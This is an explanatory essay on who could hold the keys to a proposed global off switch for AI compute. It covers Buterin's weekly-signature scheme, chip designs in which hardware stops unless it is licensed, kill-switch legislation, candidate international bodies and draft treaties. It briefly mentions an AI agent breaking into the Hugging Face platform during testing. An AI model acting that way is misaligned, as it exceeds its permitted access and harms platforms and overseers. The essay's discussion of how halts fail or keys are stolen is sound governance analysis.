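# Who could be trusted to hold a global off switch for AI compute?

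## What would the switch do, and what power would its key holders have?

A global off switch for AI compute is a standing arrangement that would let a few institutions stop or slow most of the world's industrial-scale AI hardware. This hardware is the specialised chips in large data centres that train and run advanced AI, not laptops, phones and other consumer devices. People who favour such a switch fear that AI could become dangerous faster than governments can respond, and they want more time to act. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, described one version in his essay *d/acc* (January 2025). The hardware would keep running only if three major international bodies signed an approval every week.

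Engineers have worked out a good deal about how such chips could function, but much less about who should sign the authorisations. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed circuit design but leaves the choice of authoriser outside the paper's scope, suggesting only that domestic regulators or the parties to an international agreement might do it. Whoever signs could halt most of the advanced AI on earth. Better chip design will not settle whether any institution could be trusted with that power.

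### Why chips, and what a signature does

Very few firms can make the hardware that advanced AI runs on. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre likens large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium because they are scarce and expensive, whereas anyone can copy software at almost no cost, send it across a border and modify it at once. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the relevant chips. Another, TSMC, manufactures the great majority of the chips, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that only a small number of allied countries would have to coordinate to get a control mechanism into all of the most advanced AI chips, because those countries contain the supply chain.

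The switch would rely on digital signatures. A signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine, but can't use that key to forge one. In Petrie's design, the manufacturer wires the public key permanently into the chip and the authoriser keeps the private key, so taking the chip apart would not reveal it. A key holder is a body that provides one of the signatures the hardware needs to keep running, and its power is to give or withhold that signature. It would not need police to bring about a halt, but somebody would still have to inspect data centres for tampering.

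### Buterin's proposal

Buterin's essay defends "d/acc", a programme of speeding up technologies that favour defence and spread power widely. Critics in the AI safety community had told him that this was too slow, because superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might be about six years away, so somebody would also have to hold back the dangerous work. His first answer was legal liability for the harm that AI causes. He would choose the hardware switch if someone convinced him that the world needed something more "muscular".

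The goal is to be able to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90–99% for one to two years at a critical period. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that shuts it down unless all three required signatures arrive each week. The signers would be major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. The same signatures would work for every device. The chip could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger, which would make it hard for the key holders to pass a valid set privately to a favoured user.

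He proposes such a large cut because he thinks the quality of AI depends heavily on available compute, above all in the early versions of a new paradigm. He thinks cutting the world's compute by 90% to 99% could decide whether people win or lose a fast contest with a runaway system. Because the cut stops short of 100%, nobody has to put kill switches in consumer laptops or force draconian measures on small countries. The cut would last only one or two years, but he suggests that a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He calls the scheme a stopgap, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now.

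He prefers hardware to rules about AI models because such rules become outdated. SB-1047, a California bill of 2024, applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model of leading quality for about $6 million. The weekly interval is meant to create pressure against extending the scheme to consumer devices, because having to go online every week for a signature is annoying.

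Buterin wants all devices treated alike mainly because of the military. He considers armed forces the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects any government's safety regulation to exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. Governments can add such exemptions one at a time to a shutdown enforced by law, but they have no practical way to grant them when a signature works for every machine or for none. He also contrasts the scheme with export controls, which in his words assume "we trust our side, but not the other side", and with Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should win a decisive lead in AI and then force limits on China. If limits are necessary, he would rather they applied to everyone equally.

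He doesn't name the bodies, explain why there should be three signatures, or say what would make a body "non-military-affiliated". His only guidance on when to withhold a signature is to look for "warning signs" that near-superintelligent AI is starting to do things that risk catastrophic damage. These omissions are understandable in a few paragraphs of a long essay, but they leave most of the difficult questions unanswered.

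### Halting by silence and halting by order

Under this scheme, a chip stops working when it runs out of licences. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch and argues for it on the grounds that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that sit in unknown places, shielded and unconnected to the internet. In the paper's proposed circuit, each chip contains thousands of small security blocks, and each block keeps a counter. The counter starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with every operation. At zero, the block shuts off the part of the chip that it controls. Hiding a chip therefore does little to keep it running, because it still needs licences.

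Each holder must sign every week for advanced AI to keep running, and because the signatures must be unanimous, any one holder can stop it worldwide by not signing. A single holder who withheld signatures for 104 weeks would produce the full two-year pause, and the other two could not restart anything in the meantime. A holder cannot order a partial slowdown, since a missing signature stops every equipped machine completely. A halt would cut the world's compute by 90–99% only if equipped machines provided that share of it. CNAS estimated that securing the hardware would take leading firms 18 months to four years, and Petrie adds that new AI chips need longer still to displace old ones, so a halt in the scheme's first years would cut far less than 90%.

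The switch would also be slow. If a holder receives evidence of danger the day after signing, the machines can still run for most of a week.

With the kill switches that politicians debated in 2026, by contrast, AI systems run by default until an official orders them to stop. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a US example, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July. In late November it was still in committee, and Lieu was pressing for its passage before the Congress ended.

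The bill makes the kind of distinctions that Buterin hoped to avoid. It applies only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, and it covers an operator offering such a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Yet the breach that prompted the bill, in which an agent built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, began during such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

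Kelly (2026) reported in early September, in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, that members of the UK House of Lords had called for emergency powers that would include an AI kill switch. The government refused within days, and the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). By 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was seeking international agreement on four guardrails. The list in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) begins with the ability to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, but does not include a switch.

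No global switch exists, and neither capital is proposing one. Some individual companies do have emergency brakes, which Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* surveyed in September. At OpenAI, staff who receive an alarm about an AI agent must pause its activity unless they identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. This is a small-scale form of halting by default, and it acts much faster than a weekly signature could.

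Apart from the difference in default, ordering a shutdown requires more knowledge than withholding a signature, but it leaves a clearer record. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, lists the questions that anyone ordering a shutdown has to answer: where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. A key holder can withhold a signature without answering any of these, so withholding is more reliable when nobody knows where the dangerous system is running. But an order is a document with an author, an addressee and usually a stated ground, and a court may be able to review it. A missing signature has none of these unless rules outside the hardware supply them. Outsiders can't tell whether the body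 withheld it because of grave evidence or failed to send it because its server was down.

### All devices or none

Other designs for controllable chips let the authoriser distinguish between users, often deliberately. CNAS proposed an operating licence specific to each chip, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The licence could lapse if the owner had acquired the chip in breach of an export control agreement or refused to take part in a legally required verification process. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls the same idea "offline licensing" and presents it partly as a tool for "dealing with less trusted actors". In Aguirre's proposal, a "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, would license a certain amount of training or use. The user would then need new permission to continue, and the governor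 could turn the model off by withholding it. Aguirre notes that several governors could share this power by each supplying a signature.

Whoever issues licences of this kind can switch off one company or country and leave its rivals running. Buterin's key holders could only stop everyone, including their own sponsors. This removes the easiest abuse, which is to turn off an opponent quietly. It also gives a holder with ties to an AI power some reason to hesitate, because that power's data centres would stop along with the rest. However, an all-or-nothing switch does not limit what a holder can demand, since the holder could still threaten to stop everyone to win a concession from one government.

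Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader shutdowns may cause more collateral damage, and few could be broader than this one. To stop one dangerous system, the key holders would also have to stop all the harmless ones in large data centres, along with any AI that defenders were using against it.

The hardware must also be designed to treat owners equally. In Petrie's main design, each security block generates a fresh random number and accepts only a licence made for that number, so an owner can't reuse an old licence. This also ties every licence to one block on one chip, so an authoriser who knows which owner is asking can refuse that owner alone. A universal signature would need some other way for the chip to tell this week's signature from last year's. Without it, key holders would have the power to refuse individual owners, which Buterin wanted to deny them.

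### Two ways to fail

The switch can go wrong in two ways. In an unwarranted halt, error, accident, extortion or politics shuts down the hardware when the danger doesn't justify it. In a failed halt, the danger is real but the hardware keeps running because the key holders are mistaken, captured by an interest, colluding or coerced.

If chips halt whenever they stop receiving licences, they could easily be shut down without the key holders intending it. Petrie notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the authorisation keys would disable the chips permanently, and that a network failure would stop licences from reaching them. The suggested remedies are to keep encrypted backups of the keys in several places, to issue licences that last for days so that engineers have time to restore the connection, and, as a last resort, to transport storage devices physically. Buterin argues that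 having the switch would do developers little harm until a critical moment came. That is true only if the signatures that keep the chips running continue to arrive in ordinary times, and anyone financing a data centre would have to allow for the chance that they might not.

The hardware stops unless the key holders keep signing, so a halt could fail without any accident if they went on signing out of habit. After a few hundred uneventful weeks, signing would be a routine task for some office, while withholding a signature would be an extraordinary act that somebody had to propose and defend. Thieves could also prevent a halt by copying the key of a body that had decided to withhold its signature and signing in its place.

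Reducing the risk of shutting down AI by mistake often increases the risk of failing to stop a dangerous system, and vice versa. Longer-lasting signatures leave more time to repair a network, but they also let a dangerous system run longer. Extra copies of a key make it harder to destroy but easier to steal. If the hardware could run on two signatures out of three, one body's failure to sign would no longer stop the world's AI by mistake, but a body that was right about a danger could not stop it alone either.

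## Which existing international bodies could hold a key?

Buterin didn't name the three signers, so anyone judging the scheme has to consider which real institutions could fill the role. A key holder needs a legal mandate, usually in a treaty, that could cover stopping privately owned machines in countries that object. It has to reach a decision every week. Its staff must know enough about AI to recognise a danger, or at least to judge somebody else's warning. It has to protect a cryptographic key from thieves, possibly including a large state's intelligence service, and from the government of the country where the key is kept. Its money shouldn't come mainly from governments or firms that stand to lose from its decisions. The United States and China both have to tolerate it, because they lead the world in AI and either could keep its own hardware out of the scheme.

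Few international bodies have a governing board that meets weekly, so in practice an official would have to sign to meet the test of speed, and the board would step in only when something seemed wrong. Boards often deadlock, and a voting rule alone doesn't settle what happens to the hardware when they do. It would stop if the board had to approve each signature, but keep running if the official could go on signing until the board objected.

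Eight existing bodies are worth trying against these tests.

| Body | Who decides, and how | Who pays | Clearest weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 15 states; nine votes and no veto from a permanent member | UN regular budget | Five states can each block it |
| UN Secretary-General | One official | UN regular budget | No power to bind states |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Board of 35 states; simple majority on most matters | Dues from member states, plus voluntary gifts | Mandate covers only nuclear matters |
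| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Conference of all members every four years; 48-state Council in between | States choose their level of dues; companies pay fees | Slow, with no power to enforce |
| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | Assembly of 15 to 25 Swiss citizens | Voluntary gifts, mostly from governments | Little expertise in advanced AI |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Informal agreement among government institutes | Each government pays for its own | No legal existence; China is outside |
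| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving as individuals | UN support and voluntary gifts | Can only advise |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Council of all members; consensus, failing that two-thirds | Dues, plus gifts from governments, firms and individuals | The United States is outside |

### The Security Council and the Secretary-General

The UN Security Council is the only candidate whose present mandate might allow it to order a halt to AI compute. Under the UN Charter, if the Council determines that a situation threatens international peace, it can order measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations and communications, and member states have agreed to carry them out. Its members keep representatives in New York so that it can meet at any time. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution.

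The effect of a veto would depend on what the Council was voting on. If the Council had to vote each week to sign, any permanent member could veto the signature and stop the chips everywhere. But if an official signed automatically until the Council voted to stop, any permanent member could veto the shutdown, even if the dangerous AI was its own.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran has already tested the arrangement in which deadlock triggers the measure. The deal suspended UN sanctions and was designed so that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could shield Iran from their return. After a formal complaint, the sanctions would return within 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, the Council did not vote to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China deny that they returned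 lawfully. A state that takes this view can decline to enforce sanctions, but its objection wouldn't keep a chip running once its signatures had run out.

The Secretary-General, the UN's chief official, could decide within hours. The Charter forbids the Secretary-General to take instructions from any government, and allows them to bring a threat to peace before the Security Council. But they cannot order a state to do anything, and the General Assembly appoints them on the Council's recommendation. The United States, a permanent member of the Council, vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali in 1996, and a successor who wanted a second term would hesitate to stop a permanent member's data centres.

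The UN's finances and computer security are no better suited to the task. The United States and China are together responsible for paying about 42% of its regular budget, which is roughly $3.45 billion for 2026. In January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" because members had not paid their dues. In 2019, hackers broke into dozens of servers at the UN's offices in Geneva and Vienna. The United States and China also increasingly disagree about the UN's role. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts China's steady support for international bodies in AI governance with the second Trump administration's retreat from them.

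### The IAEA and its dispute with Iran

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries don't divert material to weapons. It has more experience than any other candidate in turning technical findings into decisions that powerful states dislike. Its recent dispute with Iran shows what a key holder might face.

A country inspected by the International Atomic Energy Agency has a safeguards agreement, which obliges it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. Inspectors report breaches to the Director General, who passes the reports to the Board of Governors. The Board can find the country in non-compliance by a simple majority of the states voting, and no state has a veto. Article XII.C of the agency's Statute then requires the Board to report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can cut off the agency's own assistance,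 but only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board adopted a resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that found Iran in non-compliance. The resolution concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had spent years investigating (Al-Monitor, 2026). According to DW, 19 states voted for it, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. A day after the vote Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States followed. According to the Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, reporting the breach to the Security Council required a separate resolution. The Board put that off to give diplomacy more time.

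The agency meanwhile lost access to much of what it was supposed to inspect. Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes. It let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but kept them out of the bombed ones. In November 2025 the Board demanded information about Iran's stock of enriched uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought more strikes on nuclear sites.

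The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), 23 states voted in favour, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Council met on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic, because China and Russia could veto any sanctions. In 2006, when the permanent members agreed, the Council responded to a referral by ordering Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, and it imposed sanctions when Iran refused.

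Governments drew opposite conclusions about the agency's credibility. The European Union argued, in a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, that the Board had to report Iran to keep its credibility. Russia, China and Iran jointly complained that the Board was politicising a technical matter. Iran's ambassador, quoted by the state broadcaster PressTV in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect. The inspectors could hardly have prevented this disagreement. Their finding came just before a military attack by one state. Another state, which had drafted the resolution, then joined the attack, and it became difficult to separate the finding from the military action.

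This record is partly encouraging for a key holder. It shows that a body in which no member has a veto can reach an unwelcome finding over the objections of two great powers, as the Board did repeatedly. When a country shut out its inspectors, the IAEA could do little except pass further resolutions. A key holder would have some leverage because it could respond by withholding its signature, but that would punish every country for one country's refusal.

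But governments probably tolerate majority voting on the Board because its findings have no binding force until the Security Council acts. If the Board held a key under the unanimity rule, a majority like the 19 of 35 states in June 2025 could directly stop most of the world's advanced AI. The large powers would probably not accept that without a veto of their own, which would bring back the Security Council's problem. The Board also normally meets about five times a year, so an official would have to handle the weekly decision.

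That official would be the Director General, whose independence is hard to protect. Argentina nominated the current one, Rafael Grossi, for UN Secretary-General in November 2025, so he needed to avoid a veto from the United States, Russia and China while reporting on matters that divided them. The agency's mandate is another obstacle. Its Statute covers atomic energy, and amending it requires a two-thirds vote of the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of the agency's 180 members.

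### The ITU and the Red Cross

The ITU is the UN agency that allocates radio frequencies and sets telecommunications standards. It has some experience with cryptographic keys, since it publishes X.509, the standard behind most of the digital certificates that secure websites. It also has better relations with both China and the United States, the two AI powers, than most international bodies do. Houlin Zhao of China led it for eight years, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States took over in 2023. However, its standards are voluntary unless governments adopt them, and its staff neither inspect data centres nor test AI models. Firms that would have to obey a halt can also join as paying members. Its Council normally meets once a year, so here too an official would have to decide whether to order a halt.

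Buterin wanted at least one signer without military affiliation, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the obvious candidate. It is a private Swiss association with a role under the Geneva Conventions, and it visits prisoners and helps civilians in war. Its Assembly chooses its own members, and governments have no seats on it. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that the ICRC's president, like the UN Secretary-General, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

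The ICRC can work on both sides of a front line only because each side believes it takes no part in the conflict. If it withheld a signature in wartime, it would stop whatever military systems ran on the equipped hardware, and the army that depended on them more would see this as an attack. Even if it always signed, both armies would know that it could refuse. In either case, it could lose its access to prisoners.

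The International Committee of the Red Cross is also short of money. It cut its 2026 budget by 17%, to 1.8 billion Swiss francs. Most of its income comes from voluntary government contributions, and the United States is usually the largest donor. In January 2022 it discovered that hackers had used a flaw it had failed to patch to reach personal data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people. If it held a key to the off switch, it would attract much better-equipped attackers.

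### The safety institutes and the UN panel

The institutions that know most about advanced AI have the least legal authority over it. The network of AI safety institutes connects government teams, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, that test leading models for dangerous abilities. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, founded it in 2024. The members share methods, but the network has no treaty and no body that could make binding decisions for them.

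China was not a founding member of the network. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 AI governance bodies and agreements and gives the network the lowest score for breadth of membership, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also classes the network as open only to states that share certain values. China describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), as a counterpart to these institutes. Even if China joined, the network would still be a set of government offices, each answering to its own ministers. One of those offices would have to hold the key on the network's behalf, or several would have to hold it and agree on how to act together.

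The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closer to a neutral source of expertise. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They summarise research once a year in a report that may inform policy but may not prescribe it. Deciding whether to withhold a signature would be prescriptive, so the Assembly would have to rewrite the panel's mandate. It would also have to give the panel a permanent office that could watch events from week to week. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the members in February 2026, and it would be unlikely to let them switch off its data centres.

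### WAICO

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Guterres attended and called the new body a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members as of August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan and Iran, but not the United States or any EU country. On 9 November China's Foreign Ministry put the number of founding members at 38 and said that China had been the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and the ministry described the organisation as still being set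 up.

In a clause-by-clause analysis of the WAICO agreement, the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) explains that a Council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the membership. If all 38 states ratified, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. With only three members, two would make a quorum, and a single vote in favour could be enough if the other state abstained. If WAICO held a key during its first months, one or two governments could therefore control it.

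WAICO's purpose doesn't fit the task well either. Its agreement limits it to civilian AI, whereas Buterin wanted a universal signature mainly so that armed forces couldn't exempt themselves. It will mainly work to spread AI, by training people in poorer countries and matching people who need AI services with suppliers. States that join to get more AI are unlikely to want to switch it off. CEIAS, a Central European think tank, expects WAICO to serve China more by building a standing group of supporters for China's positions at the UN than by shaping the rules.

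WAICO would also keep the key in Shanghai, within reach of the Chinese state, which gives the US government an easy reason to object. A key at UN headquarters in New York would likewise be within reach of the US government.

### Three possible trios

A trio within the UN system might consist of the Secretary-General, the IAEA and the ITU. Each has its own staff, and they would keep their keys in three different cities. But they depend on largely the same governments for money and appointments, so one large power could press all three to keep signing through a real danger. The United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving 66 international organisations, so its threats to leave and stop paying would be believable. Accidents would affect each holder separately, and a single accident could stop the hardware. Compared with a single holder, this trio would increase the risk of a mistaken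 halt more than it would reduce the risk of a failed one. Replacing the Secretary-General with the Security Council would help with the missing mandate but give five states a formal veto.

The safety institutes, WAICO and the ICRC would be far more independent of one another. No government has much influence over all three, so a single government would be less able to keep a dangerous system running by pressuring them. This is probably the closest existing match to what Buterin had in mind. Yet the United States would dominate one key and China another, and either could halt the world's equipped hardware during a dispute over, say, Taiwan or tariffs. It would have to stop its own data centres too, but that would deter a country less if it was losing the AI race. The ICRC's neutrality would be of little use in such a dispute, because its signature alone couldn't restart the hardware.

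Someone who cared most about sound judgement might choose the UN panel for its knowledge of AI, the IAEA for its experience of inspection, and the ICRC for its distance from governments. This combination would need the most changes, because none of these bodies has a mandate to shut down computers, and the United States has already voted against the panel's members. It would also be less independent than it appears, because the IAEA and the ICRC know little about advanced AI and would have to rely on the panel's assessment. If the panel overlooked a danger, all three would probably sign.

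## Would a body built for the purpose do better?

Nobody designed the existing bodies to stop computers, so several researchers have proposed new ones. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with a commentary on every article. The treaty would create a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, to hold back superintelligence for decades if necessary.

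Unlike Buterin's plan, theirs would impose restrictions from the first day, while existing AI services kept running. Members would ban AI training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, and smaller ones would not. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than that in a monitored facility.

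### Who decides under the MIRI draft

Article III creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council has two members at first, the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the Director-General who runs the technical body, and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. It acts only by consensus, so either member can block a decision. Either can also veto decisions of the technical body, which tracks chips, checks how owners use them and decides what research to restrict. The Council may invite other states to its debates, but they have no vote.

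The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council can recall them. Because the Council needs consensus, one superpower probably couldn't dismiss a Director-General alone, but either could block a second term. A first-term Director-General would therefore have the same reason as a UN Secretary-General to avoid offending either country.

If waiting for the Council would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. These emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. One official could thus lower the world's training limit overnight, but either superpower could restore the old limit a month later by withholding its approval. A superpower might not have to wait that long, since its general veto over the technical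 body has no stated exception for emergencies.

Under Article IV, a training run between the two limits cannot start until an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, approve it in writing. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes. Once the run is under way, the technical body can pause it if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, and can extend the pause to a whole class of runs. The pause lasts until the technical body considers it safe to continue.

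These rules make a run easier to stop before anyone has evidence about the model than afterwards. A Chinese inspector could prevent an American company from starting a run. But if China approved the run and the model then alarmed the technical body, the United States could veto the order to pause it, even if the experts had correctly identified the danger.

Two provisions come close to an off switch. The Council may disable chips remotely if nobody can verify that their owners are complying and engineers have built a way to do it. If the technical body decides that its checks can't rule out forbidden uses of some hardware, the owners must turn that hardware off. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues also mention mutual kill switches, with which the United States and China could permanently shut down each other's clusters, and a licensing system in which new chips would need approval from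 several parties to keep running. The licensing system resembles Buterin's proposal, but its purpose would be to stop countries from leaving the treaty. The draft leaves out both ideas and uses only minimal means of deterring withdrawal.

### Why two members, and who bears the cost

Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty can't work without the United States and China, and that formal power should reflect this. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months. They also argue that the coalition can adapt faster if fewer governments have to agree to each change. They say the Council could admit other countries with influence over AI, and they let negotiators decide which. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this.

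The design also suits two governments that distrust each other. Each would use its own intelligence agencies to check the other's compliance, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned, so neither would have to take the Director-General's word about the other.

Other countries would accept the same obligations without a vote. They could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and any it adopted would bind everyone. A French laboratory would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector for a medium-sized run, while France would have no say over runs in California. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, could not approve the sale of a chip-making machine unless both superpowers agreed. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its chip-making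 equipment. In return for accepting these terms, members could keep using AI hardware under supervision, while the coalition would try to deny that hardware to everyone else.

The Council's members would fund the regular budget and decide how to divide the bill. This would spare smaller countries the expense, but it would also mean the technical body got its regular income from the two governments it most needed to restrain.

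Those governments could also protect themselves from investigation. A challenge inspection needs consensus, so either could block a visit to its own sites and, apparently, a finding that it had broken the treaty. AMC Insights (2026), an Uppsala University publication, warns that states have historically not invoked challenge inspections when the violator had a great-power patron. It recommends automatic triggers based on unusual patterns of computing, so that an inspection wouldn't require one state to accuse another. MIRI's draft has no such trigger, and the suspected violator could itself be a great power.

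If the Council deadlocks, Article XII allows any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project to take "protective actions" against it. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes, though except in emergencies, members should first try milder measures such as sanctions. The Council reviews the actions afterwards, but a superpower that had attacked could presumably block a finding against itself. One superpower's last resort against a dangerous project in the other would therefore be to attack its data centres. Withholding a signature would be much less dangerous, which is a serious argument for adding a switch to such a treaty.

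### The same treaty with fifteen seats

MIRI's researchers have also worked on a more inclusive version. In the August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described an international body modelled on the IAEA. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a similar agency in detail. Most of its technical rules match those of the November draft, but it distributes power very differently.

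| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Council of the United States and China | Council of 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states; a conference of all members sets policy |
| How the Council votes | Consensus | Majority; two-thirds to appoint or recall the Director-General |
| Who can block | Either member | No single state |
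| Who pays | Council members | All members, on a scale derived from UN dues |
| Emergency change after 30 days | Lapses unless both agree | Lapses unless a majority of those voting agree |
| Medium-sized training run if nobody responds | Cannot start | Can start after 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time |

The last row shows whether a run stops only when ordered to or also when no one acts. The fifteen-seat agency would have to order a medium-sized run to stop, so if it were overworked or timid, such runs would go ahead. Under the November draft they would stop, which reduces the risk of missing a danger but lets either superpower hold up everyone's research by not sending an inspector.

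The fifteen-seat Council needs ten members for a quorum, so six votes could keep an emergency limit in force over the objections of both Washington and Beijing. This is its main advantage as a key holder and the main reason to doubt that it will ever exist. The If Anyone Builds It draft concedes in its commentary that governments might not trust an agency with this much authority, or might doubt its independence from its strongest members. The wider structure is meant for a world where many governments already recognise the danger.

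### Agencies, audits and a pause button

The idea of an IAEA for AI goes back at least to spring 2023, when OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed one for superintelligence, according to the Carnegie Endowment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) developed the idea into a plan. National regulators would assess and approve advanced models, and an International AI Agency would monitor the regulators and harmonise their rules. A separate agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar countries without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips.

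In this plan, national governments decide about particular models and the countries that export chips handle enforcement, so the agency would not need a key. If it copied the IAEA's constitution, a majority of its board would decide whether a country met the standard, no state could block the decision alone, and members would pay dues. But refusing to sell new chips to a country does nothing about the chips it already has, so this arrangement could slow a dangerous project but not stop it in a week.

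*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Trager, 2024), which draws on work with Lewis Ho and others, describes several possible institutions, including one that would set standards for advanced AI and help countries meet them. Its precedents include the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The aviation and money-laundering bodies check whether countries' rules are adequate, but rely on other countries and on markets to punish those that fall short. These two bodies offer little guidance on how an international official should shut down a private company's machines.

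*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would give an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The present network has no such legal power. The treaty's effect would depend on whether one institute could order a pause or all of them had to agree. In either case, governments would still employ the people making the decision.

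Other proposals focus on the technology. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, describe a "Compute Pause Button". It combines chips that stop at a set amount of computation, offline licences, a global register of chips and limits on production. An expert panel would regularly revise the thresholds. They write of "policymakers" pressing the button but leave largely open who these would be, who could overrule them and who would pay. This matters because a single government could use the same equipment as easily as a world body could.

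In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that it is possible to constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. Reliable audits would help any key holder, especially one with few experts of its own. But somebody would still need the authority to act on a bad report, and the same questions about vetoes and funding would apply to them.

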